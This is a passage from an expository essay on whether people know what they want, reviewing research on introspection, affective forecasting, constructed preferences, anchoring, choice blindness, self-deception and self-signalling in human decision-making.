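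People also misjudged how much some qualities mattered to them. Both sexes, but especially women, liked good looks more than they said. Women overstated the importance of earning potential and men understated it. The women's errors fit a conventional idea of what women want, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. But men's understatement of looks doesn't fit the conventional idea that men care a great deal about them.

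Part of the gap may arise because the comparison is difficult. A woman may sincerely and correctly say that she prefers ambitious men, other things being equal, and never meet two men who differ only in ambition. She also has to judge each man's ambition from conversation. The results still count against using a list of stated ideals to predict whom a particular person will like, since most of the list's predictive power comes from preferences that nearly everyone shares.

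### Predicting how much one will like something

People's predictions of their future feelings, which psychologists call *affective forecasts*, can be wrong even when they know exactly what they want now. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference for several years, but former assistant professors who had been refused tenure reported being about as happy as those who had received it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people explain away and adapt to bad news, but don't expect to. Because the forecasts and the later reports came from different people, the comparison could not show how far any one professor's forecast was off.

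The tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings later became known as the *impact bias*. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that much of it comes from how researchers ask the question. A voter asked how happy she will be if her candidate wins predicts her feelings about the victory. After the election, the researchers ask how happy she is in general, without mentioning the election. Her answer also reflects her job and her health, so her prediction looks exaggerated. In their studies of an election and an exam grade, people accurately predicted how intensely they would feel about the event itself and overestimated only their general feelings.

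Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied, in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, that the bias also appears in studies whose questions rule out this misunderstanding. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because Levine and colleagues accept that an event will usually affect a person's overall happiness less than she would expect from imagining it, since most of the time she will be thinking about something else. That overall effect is probably what matters to someone deciding whether to spend six years working for tenure.

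People can exaggerate how much they will enjoy their options and still rank them correctly. If a traveller expects to enjoy Rome at 9 out of 10 and Oslo at 7, but would enjoy them at 7 and 5, she will still choose correctly between them. The exaggeration misleads her when she weighs Rome against something she values more accurately, such as the money it would cost. Forecasts also predict differences between people better than they predict absolute levels of feeling. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalysed earlier forecasting studies and found that people who predicted stronger feelings than others did also tended to report stronger feelings later.

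### Where people turn out to be accurate

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Researchers who study more ordinary choices have found much better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies of choices between options that differ in several ways, like homes to rent or films to watch. A renter might score each flat on rent, size and location, give each feature a weight, and choose the flat with the highest total:

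> value of a flat = (weight of rent × its score on rent) + (weight of size × its score on size) + …

Someone choosing a flat might weigh several features, or she might just pick the cheapest and ignore everything else. Morris and colleagues asked participants to make a series of choices and then describe how they thought they had made them. The researchers used a computer model to work out which method and weights best explained each person's choices, and compared these with the person's own account.

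The weights people reported correlated with the weights in their choices at 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study. Between a third and a half of participants described their method entirely correctly, two to three times as many as would have by guessing. Morris and colleagues also asked decision scientists to predict the results, and they substantially underestimated how well people knew their weights.

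These correlations are far higher than those in the partner studies, and the difference in task may explain much of the gap. When an experimenter lists each option's features and then asks about those same features, participants don't have to guess which causes to consider. Nobody told the shoppers that position might matter, and speed daters have no list of each other's qualities. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the controlled settings they tested. More than half of their participants were also wrong about some part of their own method.

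People can even know about reactions that psychologists had assumed were hidden from them. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly a person sorts pictures and words under different pairings, such as when faces from one social group share a key with pleasant words. Many psychologists thought the test revealed unconscious attitudes, because its results often differ from what people say about the same groups. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Hahn, Judd and colleagues asked people to predict their own results for five social groups before taking the test. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, and were not based only on guesses about how people in general would score.

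Yet when the same researchers asked people in the usual way how they felt about the groups, the answers matched the test results poorly. This suggests that people had noticed their immediate reactions but did not count them as their attitudes. A researcher who asked only the usual question would have wrongly concluded that people were unaware of these reactions. A quick favourable reaction is not the same as a want, but by analogy, people may be aware of a want even if they leave it out of their answer to a broad question.

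### From the experiments to scepticism about motives

Some philosophers and psychologists have concluded from the experiments on reasons that people cannot know their own motives. The philosopher Hubacher Haerle, in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, examines this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person knows her motive only if the motive she names helped to cause what she did.
2. She must also be right by more than luck, which means she needs a way of identifying her motives that is reliable.
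3. In the experiments, something that people did not notice caused their choices, and they named something else.
4. So the motives they named did not cause their choices.
5. People explain themselves in the same way outside the laboratory.
6. So people do not know their motives, except perhaps by luck.

The psychologist Nick Chater holds the stronger view that people have no motives, and that interpreting a real person is like interpreting a character in a novel. Others, including Wilson, accept that people have motives and sometimes name them correctly. Hubacher Haerle still counts them as sceptics because he thinks their view implies that people get their motives right too rarely to meet the second condition.

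He accepts the first two premises but disputes the step from the third to the fourth. That step works only if each action has a single cause, an assumption he calls "the myth of the one true motive". A shopper may have chosen the right-hand stockings partly because of their position and partly because they looked nicest to her. Or their position may have made them look nicest, and she chose them for that reason. In either case, her statement that she chose them because they looked nicest is true but incomplete.

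Hubacher Haerle applies the same reasoning to Wilson's example of a fast-food customer who orders a chicken sandwich because it is healthier than a burger. She doesn't realise that meeting an obese person earlier in the day made her think about her own weight. The meeting explains why she was thinking about health, but she still chose the sandwich for her health. Nobody could list every cause of an action, so leaving one out doesn't show that she is ignorant of her motive.

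This is a good answer to people who treat the stocking study as proof that the shoppers' reasons were fictions. It is less useful when people deny that something influenced them. The students who said their dislike of the teacher had not affected their view of his accent were wrong, however many causes that view had. The answer also does not help with the readers of *Rabbit, Run*, who named a cause that apparently had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson admit that those readers may have been saying what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear, so that study is not conclusive either.

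Hubacher Haerle concedes that his reply does not cover choice blindness, because a participant's reason for preferring the face she rejected cannot have caused her to choose the other one. He answers instead that people seldom encounter card tricks in daily life. This is a strong objection to the fifth premise, because choice blindness shows that people can invent a reason without realising it, but not how often they do so when nobody has deceived them.

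A sceptic could also demand that a person know which of her motives mattered most. Hubacher Haerle admits that this requirement makes scepticism more plausible, since the position of an item can predict choices much better than the reasons people give, but he is not convinced that knowledge requires so much. The results from Morris and colleagues are a better answer to the sceptic, because their participants could often say how much each feature had counted. The general argument for scepticism therefore fails at the fifth premise as well as at the fourth. The narrower conclusion that people are poor judges of influences they have no reason to suspect still holds.

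### When to trust a report

People's reports are most reliable when they are asked about specific, visible features of options in front of them or choices they have just made. Morris and colleagues found that statements like "Rent mattered more to me than size" are fairly accurate. "I would like someone ambitious" is a less dependable guide to whom a person will like, and "the order of the options made no difference to me" deserves little trust without a test. People's forecasts of how an event will make them feel predict their feelings while they think about the event better than their general happiness a year later.

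The way people are questioned also affects how accurate their reports are. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues in which people who had a guided interview about their choice detected 80% of switches, while those without one detected 33%. Asking people to analyse their reasons, however, can make their reports less accurate. Wilson and colleagues asked some participants to write down why they liked or disliked some puzzles before rating them. These participants' ratings predicted how long they would play with each puzzle much less well than the ratings of participants who hadn't written down reasons. Asking people to concentrate on their feelings instead tends to make their reports match their behaviour more closely. A market researcher who wants to know which of two jams a shopper prefers should therefore let her taste both and ask which she likes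 before asking why.

Most of these experiments concern small choices made in a few minutes. Someone deciding whether to change career can take months, keep a diary and talk to friends. Hubacher Haerle expects these methods to work better than introspecting alone and in a hurry. But a person making a career decision also has more reason to want a flattering answer than someone choosing stockings, and more time to talk themselves into one.

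## Preferences that are formed when the question is asked

A psychologist who calls someone's report of a preference wrong has to assume that the person had a preference before being asked. Many decision researchers doubt that people always do. They think people often work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so there is no earlier preference for the answer to match or contradict. They call preferences formed this way *constructed preferences*.

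A constructed preference is formed when the question is asked, while a hidden one already exists. Suppose a woman tells a recruiter that she would rather have an interesting job than a well-paid one. If she has a hidden preference for money, her answer is false, and a better method of asking might uncover the preference. But if she had no preference before the recruiter asked, no method could have uncovered one. Her preference may also be partly settled. She may be sure that she would turn down a dull job that paid an extra $1,000 a year and take one that paid an extra $100,000, but be undecided about the sums in between.

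### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). Students were given pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In each pair, the safe bet gave a high chance of a modest prize, and the long shot gave a lower chance of a large one. The students chose the bet they would rather play and later put a price on each bet separately.

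Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed one male student about his answers to this pair, in which he played for points that he could exchange for money:

| | Win | Lose | Average result | His three selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Safe bet | 400 points (35 in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

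He chose the safe bet all three times. His selling price was supposed to be the number of points that he would find exactly as good as playing the bet, and the rules of the game made it in his interest to state it honestly. Writing L for the long shot, S for the safe bet and ~ for "exactly as good as", his final prices imply:

> L ~ 550 points, and S ~ 400 points.
> He prefers 550 points to 400 points.
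> So L ≻ S.

But his choices imply S ≻ L. Strict preference is asymmetric, so no single ranking of the two bets fits both his choices and his prices.

An experimenter who owned both bets could exploit this by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and then buying the safe bet back for 400. This would leave him 150 points poorer without having played either bet, and the experimenter could start again. Economists call this a *money pump*.

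Most students in the first experiment answered as he did. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that careless mistakes would have produced about as many reversals in each direction, but students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. The students were not indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. Reversals were less common when students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. In a later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

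Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to differences in how people price bets and how they choose between them. Someone pricing a bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the odds, usually too little, because it is hard to convert a probability into points. Someone choosing between two bets can compare them feature by feature, without starting from the prize. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more students priced the long shot above the safe bet, but no more of them chose it. When the long shot's possible loss was larger, fewer students chose it, but its price did not fall.

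A defender of settled preferences can reply that the student preferred the safe bet all along and priced the bets wrongly. The interviews partly support this reply. Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out the inconsistency to eleven students, and six changed an answer after a little persuasion, as people do when they notice an error. Three more changed an answer only after hearing about the money pump. Two insisted that all of their answers reflected their true feelings, and it is hard to see what single ranking they could have had. The bets in each pair were also nearly equal in average value, which is when one would most expect preferences to be unsettled. The reversals are therefore weak evidence about choices between options that differ greatly in value.

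### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether people know what ordinary goods are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew they might have to buy one of the products. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Psychologists call a number that shifts later answers towards it an *anchor*.

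Although the prices depended on an irrelevant number, they were orderly. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If the first price she considers falls within that range, almost anything can determine whether she accepts it. She then keeps her later prices consistent with that decision.

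A shopper might reasonably take a number as a hint about a keyboard's retail price, so the researchers turned to something without a market price, an unpleasant noise played through headphones. They played it to 132 people and asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group later asked for about 40 cents on average to hear such noises, and the second for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. It did not close in an auction either, where bidders who had first been asked about a high amount earned 59 cents per noise and those first asked about a low amount earned 8.

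In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, people with high social security numbers asked for more money to hear the noise, but when they compared it with missing a bus or finding that their milk had gone off, they ranked it as no more annoying than others did. They seem to have had a fairly settled view of how unpleasant the noise was, but not of what it was worth in money. An anchor also changed how many seconds of noise people would accept to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, so the problem is not confined to money.

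Later researchers have often found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries, according to their abstract (quoted in Collins, *Replicating anchoring effects*). Maniadis, Tufano and List reran the first noise experiment and found a difference of 28.57% between the high and low anchors, about half the original effect. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that this result is consistent with the original.

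Small samples may have made the early effects look larger than they are. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that anchoring studies routinely have less than a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. When such a study does detect one, its estimate of the effect's size tends to be too large. They repeated a study in which an anchor had raised bids by 31%, this time with a 96% chance of detecting an effect instead of 46%, and their results ruled out an increase that large.

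Anchoring in general is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results, finds a large average effect (0.825 standard deviations), which remains large after a correction for unpublished failures. But the review covers estimates of facts as well as prices, and the evidence points to smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number or when people have a financial reason to answer carefully. The keyboard experiment had both features, so its threefold difference is probably not typical. It is safer to conclude that people are often unsure what price to put on something, and that a number they think is informative can influence them.

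### Adopting an answer one did not give

In the original choice-blindness experiment, many participants defended a photograph they had rejected. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, tested whether people go on to prefer the option they mistakenly defended. The experimenters again switched photographs of faces, then had participants choose between the same pairs a second time. Participants were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice. They also rated it as more attractive when they later saw it on its own.

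The effect can outlast the session. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on current political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further if the researchers had asked them to give arguments for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

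These participants treated an answer they believed they had given as a precedent, much as Ariely and colleagues suggest that shoppers do. They may still have had an attitude to begin with, since people can argue themselves out of a settled opinion, and those who argued for the false answer changed their views the most. The participants who corrected the false answers evidently remembered what they had said, or still disagreed with the false answer.

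### Whether there is anything underneath

Nick Chater, who co-wrote the 2014 study of faces, draws a much stronger conclusion. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no store of beliefs, motives and preferences beneath their conscious thoughts. In his view, the brain improvises each one when it needs it, using memories of earlier improvisations, which is why people stay recognisably the same from day to day. Chater compares this with vision. Someone looking round a room feels that she sees all of it in detail, but she sees only a small patch sharply at any moment, and the rest becomes detailed when she looks at it. In the same way, she feels that she has a full set of preferences because an answer comes to her whenever she asks herself what she prefers.

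If Chater is right, people have no hidden wants, because nothing lies below awareness. *Behavioral economists, can people really know what they want?*, a guest blog post in the Christian Science Monitor, takes a milder position. It questions whether people have the idealised preferences that economists attribute to them, which are those they would show with full knowledge and perfect willpower, and it describes people as finding out what they want by experimenting with their choices. This position is compatible with people having ordinary preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee.

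The main objection to Chater is that people are often consistent. The student with the two gambles gave contradictory answers to two kinds of question, but he chose the same bet three times and priced the safe one at 400 points three times. The business students agreed almost unanimously that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball. Morris and colleagues could explain people's choices, such as which flat to rent, with a stable set of weights. Fudenberg and colleagues found weak anchoring for common goods, which also suggests that people already have some idea of what a familiar good is worth.

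Chater can answer that precedents produce this consistency. Ariely and colleagues similarly argue that someone who remembered all her past choices and tried not to contradict them would seem to have stable preferences, even if her first choice had been arbitrary. Consistency therefore does not show that she had a preference before she first chose. But if a woman's memories of twenty years of breakfasts lead her to choose tea over coffee every morning, she now ranks tea above coffee, and that is all a preference requires. For familiar choices, Chater's claim is mostly about how the brain produces a preference, not about whether the person has one.

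Cravings are a more serious problem for Chater's thesis. The cocaine users favoured one button while insisting that they were trying both equally. Their want did not come from answering a question about themselves, because their answer contradicted it. The thesis is most convincing for unfamiliar questions, such as what an hour of noise is worth or whether to emigrate, where a person has few precedents and no strong inclination either way.

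### Telling a hidden want from an absent one

Suppose a man says he doesn't want a promotion, but his sister suspects he does. If he secretly wants one, that desire should have affected his behaviour before she raised the subject. He might have volunteered for work that senior managers would see, or lost sleep when a colleague was promoted. If he has no settled preference, his behaviour should show no such pattern until someone asks him, and then he should start to act on whatever he answered.

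His sister could also ask in different ways. If his want is hidden, he may deny it however she words the question, while less direct evidence, such as what he gives up free evenings for, still suggests that he wants the promotion. If the want is absent, his answers should change with the wording, the order of the options or the last thing he heard. A researcher could also lead him to believe that he had once said he wanted the promotion. He might adopt this answer and keep to it if he has no settled want, but he should return to his old behaviour if he has one, hidden or not, though a long enough argument might change the want itself.

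Ariely and colleagues report an experiment in which 44 students may have formed their preferences as they were questioned. When first asked whether they would listen to a noise again, 55% agreed for 10 cents and 73% for 90 cents, a difference that could have been chance. By the third noise, after the students had considered other sums and set their own prices, 41% agreed for 10 cents and 82% for 90. Someone who already had a price for the noise should have responded to the size of the payment from the start. However, the groups were small, and the students may simply have needed practice with the task.

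Steady behaviour can also mislead an observer looking for a hidden preference. An employee may keep her company's default savings rate for ten years out of inertia. To find out whether she prefers that rate, the observer would have to change the default and see whether she returns to the old rate.

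## Why an agent might hide a want from itself

The man who tells his sister he doesn't want a promotion might want one without knowing it, even if he has no reason to hide the want from himself. But if he looks down on ambitious people, he has a motive for believing he isn't one of them. If that motive keeps him from seeing that he wants the promotion, he is deceiving himself. Many philosophers find this puzzling, because it seems he would have to know about the want to hide it.

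### How a person could fool himself

A liar knows a truth that his victim doesn't. If people deceive themselves in the way they lie to others, a man who hides from himself that he wants a promotion must believe both that he wants it and that he doesn't. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, calls this the static puzzle, because it concerns the man's beliefs at a single moment. The dynamic puzzle is how he could get into such a state, since he would have to carry out a plan to mislead himself, and the plan would be unlikely to work if he knew about it.

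Some philosophers still model self-deception on lying, and separate the deceiver from the deceived. One way is to separate them in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of her crimes and forges her diary, expecting to forget doing so. When investigators question her a year later, she relies on the false evidence and sincerely believes she is innocent. This is possible, but most people who deceive themselves don't plan months ahead. Donald Davidson and others therefore divide the mind into parts that exist at the same time. Davidson supposes only that a boundary keeps conflicting attitudes apart. Others suppose that the deceiving part has its own beliefs and intentions, and some also give it its own goals.

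The evidence for such divisions is thin. In the 1970s the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some people failed to recognise their own voice, but their skin reacted as if they had. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people believed both that the voice was theirs and that it wasn't. Mele objects that a skin reaction doesn't amount to a belief, and that other researchers found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a more convincing case, a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. When researchers asked him whether a target was present, he denied seeing targets on the left much faster than he answered when there was no target. He had apparently found the target and stopped searching, even though he said it wasn't there. His case shows that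 a mind can be divided in this way, but he was one patient with a damaged brain, and ordinary minds may not be divided like his.

Mele treats self-deception as a mistake that a desire can cause without the person intending it, rather than as a lie to oneself. In Mele's example, a student called Sid is in love with his classmate Roz. When she refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. He can make this mistake without first believing that she doesn't love him and then hiding that belief from himself. Desires can also make people explain away unwelcome evidence, focus on the pleasant part of it, or search harder for support than for objections.

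An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda supports Mele's view. Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such pattern. When the article described only a modest risk, the heavy consumers among the women were as convinced as the others. They presumably read the frightening article more critically or less carefully, and we need not suppose that any of them meant to deceive herself.

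According to Mele, someone deceives himself in acquiring a belief if the belief is false, his motives bias how he treats the evidence, this biased treatment leads him to the belief, and the evidence he has favours the opposite conclusion. He can meet these conditions without intending to deceive himself and without also believing the truth, so neither puzzle arises.

Critics reply that only an intention to deceive themselves can explain why people believe some things they would like to be true but not others. Mele answers that what people believe depends on how much a mistake would harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Josh, who loves a brand of chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. He needs a lot of evidence before he will believe that they do. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, eating that chocolate could ruin his credibility,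 and he would take the same evidence more seriously. Mele's account doesn't predict every case, but it is no worse than appealing to intentions, since nobody has explained why people intend to deceive themselves only on some occasions.

Another objection is that people who deceive themselves often behave as if they knew the truth. Ellen, for example, says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results and hurries away when her teacher wants to discuss them. Mele replies that merely suspecting she is doing badly would be enough to explain her behavior. Similarly, a man who changes the subject whenever a colleague's promotion comes up may only suspect that he is ambitious.

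In one of Mele's examples, Ann wants her parents' love and believes they would love her if she were a successful lawyer, so she enrols in law school. She thinks she is going only because she would like to be a lawyer. Mele argues that her desire for her parents' love can motivate her without any part of her believing that it does. A person can therefore have a hidden want without a hidden belief about it. Ann may not even be deceiving herself, since that would require a motive for her mistake, such as pride in her independence.

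A self-deceiver may want something to be true, or may only want to believe it. In *What Does the Self-Deceiver Want?*, Pedrini (2012) discusses Nicole, who refuses to believe that her husband is having an affair with her best friend. Nicole changes her route to avoid passing the friend's house on evenings when he says he is out. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser thinks she mainly wants to believe that he is faithful. Pedrini thinks she wants him to be faithful, because otherwise she would have no reason to work so hard at explaining the evidence away. When the belief is about a want, these motives can lead to different behaviour. A man who wants to be free of ambition may turn down a promotion, while one who only wants to think of himself as unambitious can pursue it, as long as he can tell himself that he is doing something else.

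### Hiding a motive from other people

Mele explains how people could come to be wrong about their wants, but not why they would have a tendency to deceive themselves at all. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested an answer in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Animals deceive one another and also evolve to detect deception. Trivers thought that natural selection might therefore favour "rendering some facts and motives unconscious", so that the deceiver doesn't give himself away. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed this into a full theory. Applied to wants, the argument runs roughly as follows:

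1. People gain by hiding some of their motives, because others would punish or avoid them for having those motives.
2. Others look for signs that a person is hiding something, and a person who knows her motive finds it hard to suppress those signs.
3. If she doesn't know her motive, she shows fewer signs of it.
4. She can still act on the motive without knowing about it.
5. So she benefits from not knowing, provided that being wrong about herself costs her less than she gains by misleading others.

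Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who believe what they say avoid the mental effort of lying. They may also be punished less if others discover the deception.

Some evidence suggests that lying produces outward signs. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, unrehearsed liars have to think hard, so they blink and fidget less, make fewer gestures, pause for longer and speak in a higher voice. But other people are bad at noticing these signs. In a 2006 review of many experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people could tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Defenders of the theory can reply that friends and colleagues, unlike strangers in an experiment, can ask questions and check the answers later. Even so, if liars usually go undetected, people have less to gain by deceiving themselves.

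It is also unclear how much a person has to believe her own story before the signs of deception disappear. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (2019) concluded from a set of experiments that people who deceive themselves carry a lighter mental load. But *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026) found that people who had received only uncertain feedback about their performance still showed some of the skin reactions and behaviour typical of deception. The paper speculates that they had partly convinced themselves they had done well. If so, partly believing a story isn't enough to remove every sign that it is false.

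The theory also implies that people who have convinced themselves are better at convincing others. In two experiments with 688 people, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, gave participants a difficult test, then told half of them they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident than the rest in their private estimates of their performance, even though the researchers paid them to be accurate. To test whether confidence helped, the researchers also gave participants unreliable feedback, which made some of them more confident by chance, and those participants were more persuasive.

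Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) found something similar in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. They paid 306 people to write about a man called Mark after watching videos of him behaving well and badly. Some had to make him seem likeable. When the flattering videos came first, these writers stopped watching sooner, formed a better opinion of him and wrote more persuasive essays. However, *The ego is no fool* (Burro and Castagnetti, 2024) reports no motivated beliefs in strategic interactions.

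These experiments concern people's opinions of their own scores or of a stranger, not their knowledge of their own wants. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), Trivers lists "false narratives of intention" among the ways people deceive themselves. Such narratives are much closer to a hidden want than those opinions are, but the persuasion experiments did not test for them.

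Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts Trivers's theory but thinks psychologists apply it too widely. In his view, people deceive themselves only if their minds contain two representations of the same thing, one accurate and one false, and the part with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. An overconfident person may have only one representation, which is too high, and so be mistaken without deceiving themselves.

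Pinker also argues that self-deception has no advantage unless there is someone else to deceive. Suppose a person ought to take a gamble with a 35% chance of success, but takes gambles only when she thinks the chance is above 50%. She could delude herself that the chance is 70%, but she would do better to keep the accurate estimate and lower her threshold to 30%, because the false estimate could mislead her in every other decision that depends on it.

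Pinker thinks that people need the accurate representation to keep in touch with reality. Mele argues that if some part of a person knew the truth, that knowledge might itself produce telltale signs, as it supposedly did in the people who failed to recognise their own voices. He thinks someone who held only the false belief would be a better deceiver. This difficulty may not arise for wants, because Ann's desire for her parents' love could lead her to choose law school without any part of her representing that she has the desire.

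### What a behaviour is for and what a person wants

Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson apply similar reasoning to everyday institutions in their book *The Elephant in the Brain*. They argue that people are often wrong about their motives in many common practices, as Hanson summarizes the thesis on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He grants that stated motives usually have some influence, but thinks it is much smaller than people suppose. Medicine is one of his main examples. In *Hidden Motives*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he says that frightened people sincerely want a doctor to make them or their relatives well. He thinks much of the medicine they get does little for their health, and that its main function is to let people show one another that they care.

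The main objection is that the purpose a behaviour served in evolution need not be something a person wants. Callard makes this point with sexual desire. Evolution may have given people this desire because it leads to children, but many people want sex and don't want children. She says she learns nothing about her own desires from the evolutionary story.

Hanson replies by distinguishing *proximate* from *distal* motives. A proximate motive is what a person has in mind when she acts. A distal motive lies in the evolutionary or cultural pressures that shaped the behaviour. Hanson thinks people hide distal motives in the sense that they offer their proximate motive as the whole explanation. He adds that distal motives explain details people can't otherwise account for, such as whom they find attractive.

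This reply doesn't show that people have hidden wants. If a person wants something and learns that her behaviour won't get it, she should change what she does. People who use contraception know that sex won't give them children, but they still have it, so a hidden want for children doesn't explain why they do. Natural selection could likewise have given people a sincere desire to care for the sick because carers earned a good reputation. Reputation would then explain how they came to have that desire. To show that they also have a hidden want for reputation, Hanson would need evidence about how they behave now, such as that they help less when nobody will know.

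Hanson's own conduct is a better argument for his view of medicine. He tells Callard that when he is ill, he reminds himself that seeing a doctor that day probably won't help much. He focuses instead on feeling cared for, and worries less about the appointment. If care from others can partly replace a doctor's visit, a desire for care may have been one of his reasons for wanting the visit. Callard asks why a parent who wants no more children can't get rid of sexual desire by the same reasoning, and Hanson says only that it might work a little. The contrast suggests that people really do want to feel cared for, whereas reproduction is mainly the evolutionary explanation for sexual desire.

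On his blog, Hanson also argues that if hidden motives are widespread, reforms that serve only an institution's stated purpose should attract little support, and people should talk more vaguely as they get closer to their real motives. He thinks he sees both patterns. Neither is strong evidence, since reforms also fail because of cost or inertia, and his claim about vague talk rests on his own impression.

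### Choosing for what the choice reveals

Von Hippel and Trivers's theory depends on an audience, but people may also want to keep bad news from themselves. In 1984 the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to hold a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The participants were then told about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and affects tolerance of cold after exercise. Some heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold better after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it worse. After a minute on an exercise bike, everyone repeated the test, and most changed their time in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Most also denied trying to change it. Changing their time could not improve their hearts, so they gained only good news about themselves.

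Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a formal model of such behaviour in 1995. *Self-signalling* means choosing partly for what the choice will tell oneself about oneself. In the model, a choice has value both for its result and for the news it brings:

> *V*(*x*) = *u*(*x*, *θ*) + *λ* × (expected value of her self-image after choosing *x*)

Here *x* is the choice and *θ* is a fact about the chooser that she cares about but cannot observe directly, such as how ambitious she is. The term *u*(*x*, *θ*) is what the result is worth to her, given *θ*. Her self-image is how likely she thinks each value of *θ* is after seeing what she chose, and *λ* is the weight she gives to that self-image.

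Suppose a nurse must decide whether to stay on her ward or become a manager. She would like to think she is devoted to her patients and not ambitious, but she can't tell by introspection and puts the chances at 50–50. In fact she is ambitious, so the manager's job is worth 3 points to her and staying is worth 0. A devoted nurse would prefer to stay. Being certain she is devoted would be worth 8 points, and being certain she is ambitious would be worth 0. Let *λ* be 1.

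| Her choice | Value of the result | Value of the news if she takes her choice at face value | Total | Value of the news if she allows for self-signalling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the ward | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Become a manager | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If she takes her choice at face value, she reasons that only a devoted nurse would stay. She stays, gives up the job she wants and becomes certain that she is devoted. If she knows about self-signalling, she realises that an ambitious nurse might also stay to feel devoted. She then learns nothing from staying, and the chance that she is devoted remains 50–50, which is worth 4 points. But becoming a manager would still prove that she is ambitious, so she stays to avoid finding out.

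If the nurse takes her choices at face value, she will stay whenever being certain of her devotion is worth more than 3 points to her. If she allows for self-signalling, she will always stay only when that certainty is worth more than 6 points. Between 3 and 6, she will stay only some of the time.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec illustrate both possibilities with a doctoral student who told friends she would finish her dissertation within the year. One of them laughed that she would never finish, and she threw her sherry in his face. She may have convinced herself by saying she would finish. Or she may have known her prospects were poor but felt unable to say so, because the admission would have been far more believable than her usual optimism.

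The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have developed related models in which a person misleads herself over time. She later remembers what she did but not why. The nurse could turn down a promotion because she was afraid of what it would reveal, and years later believe she had done it for her patients.

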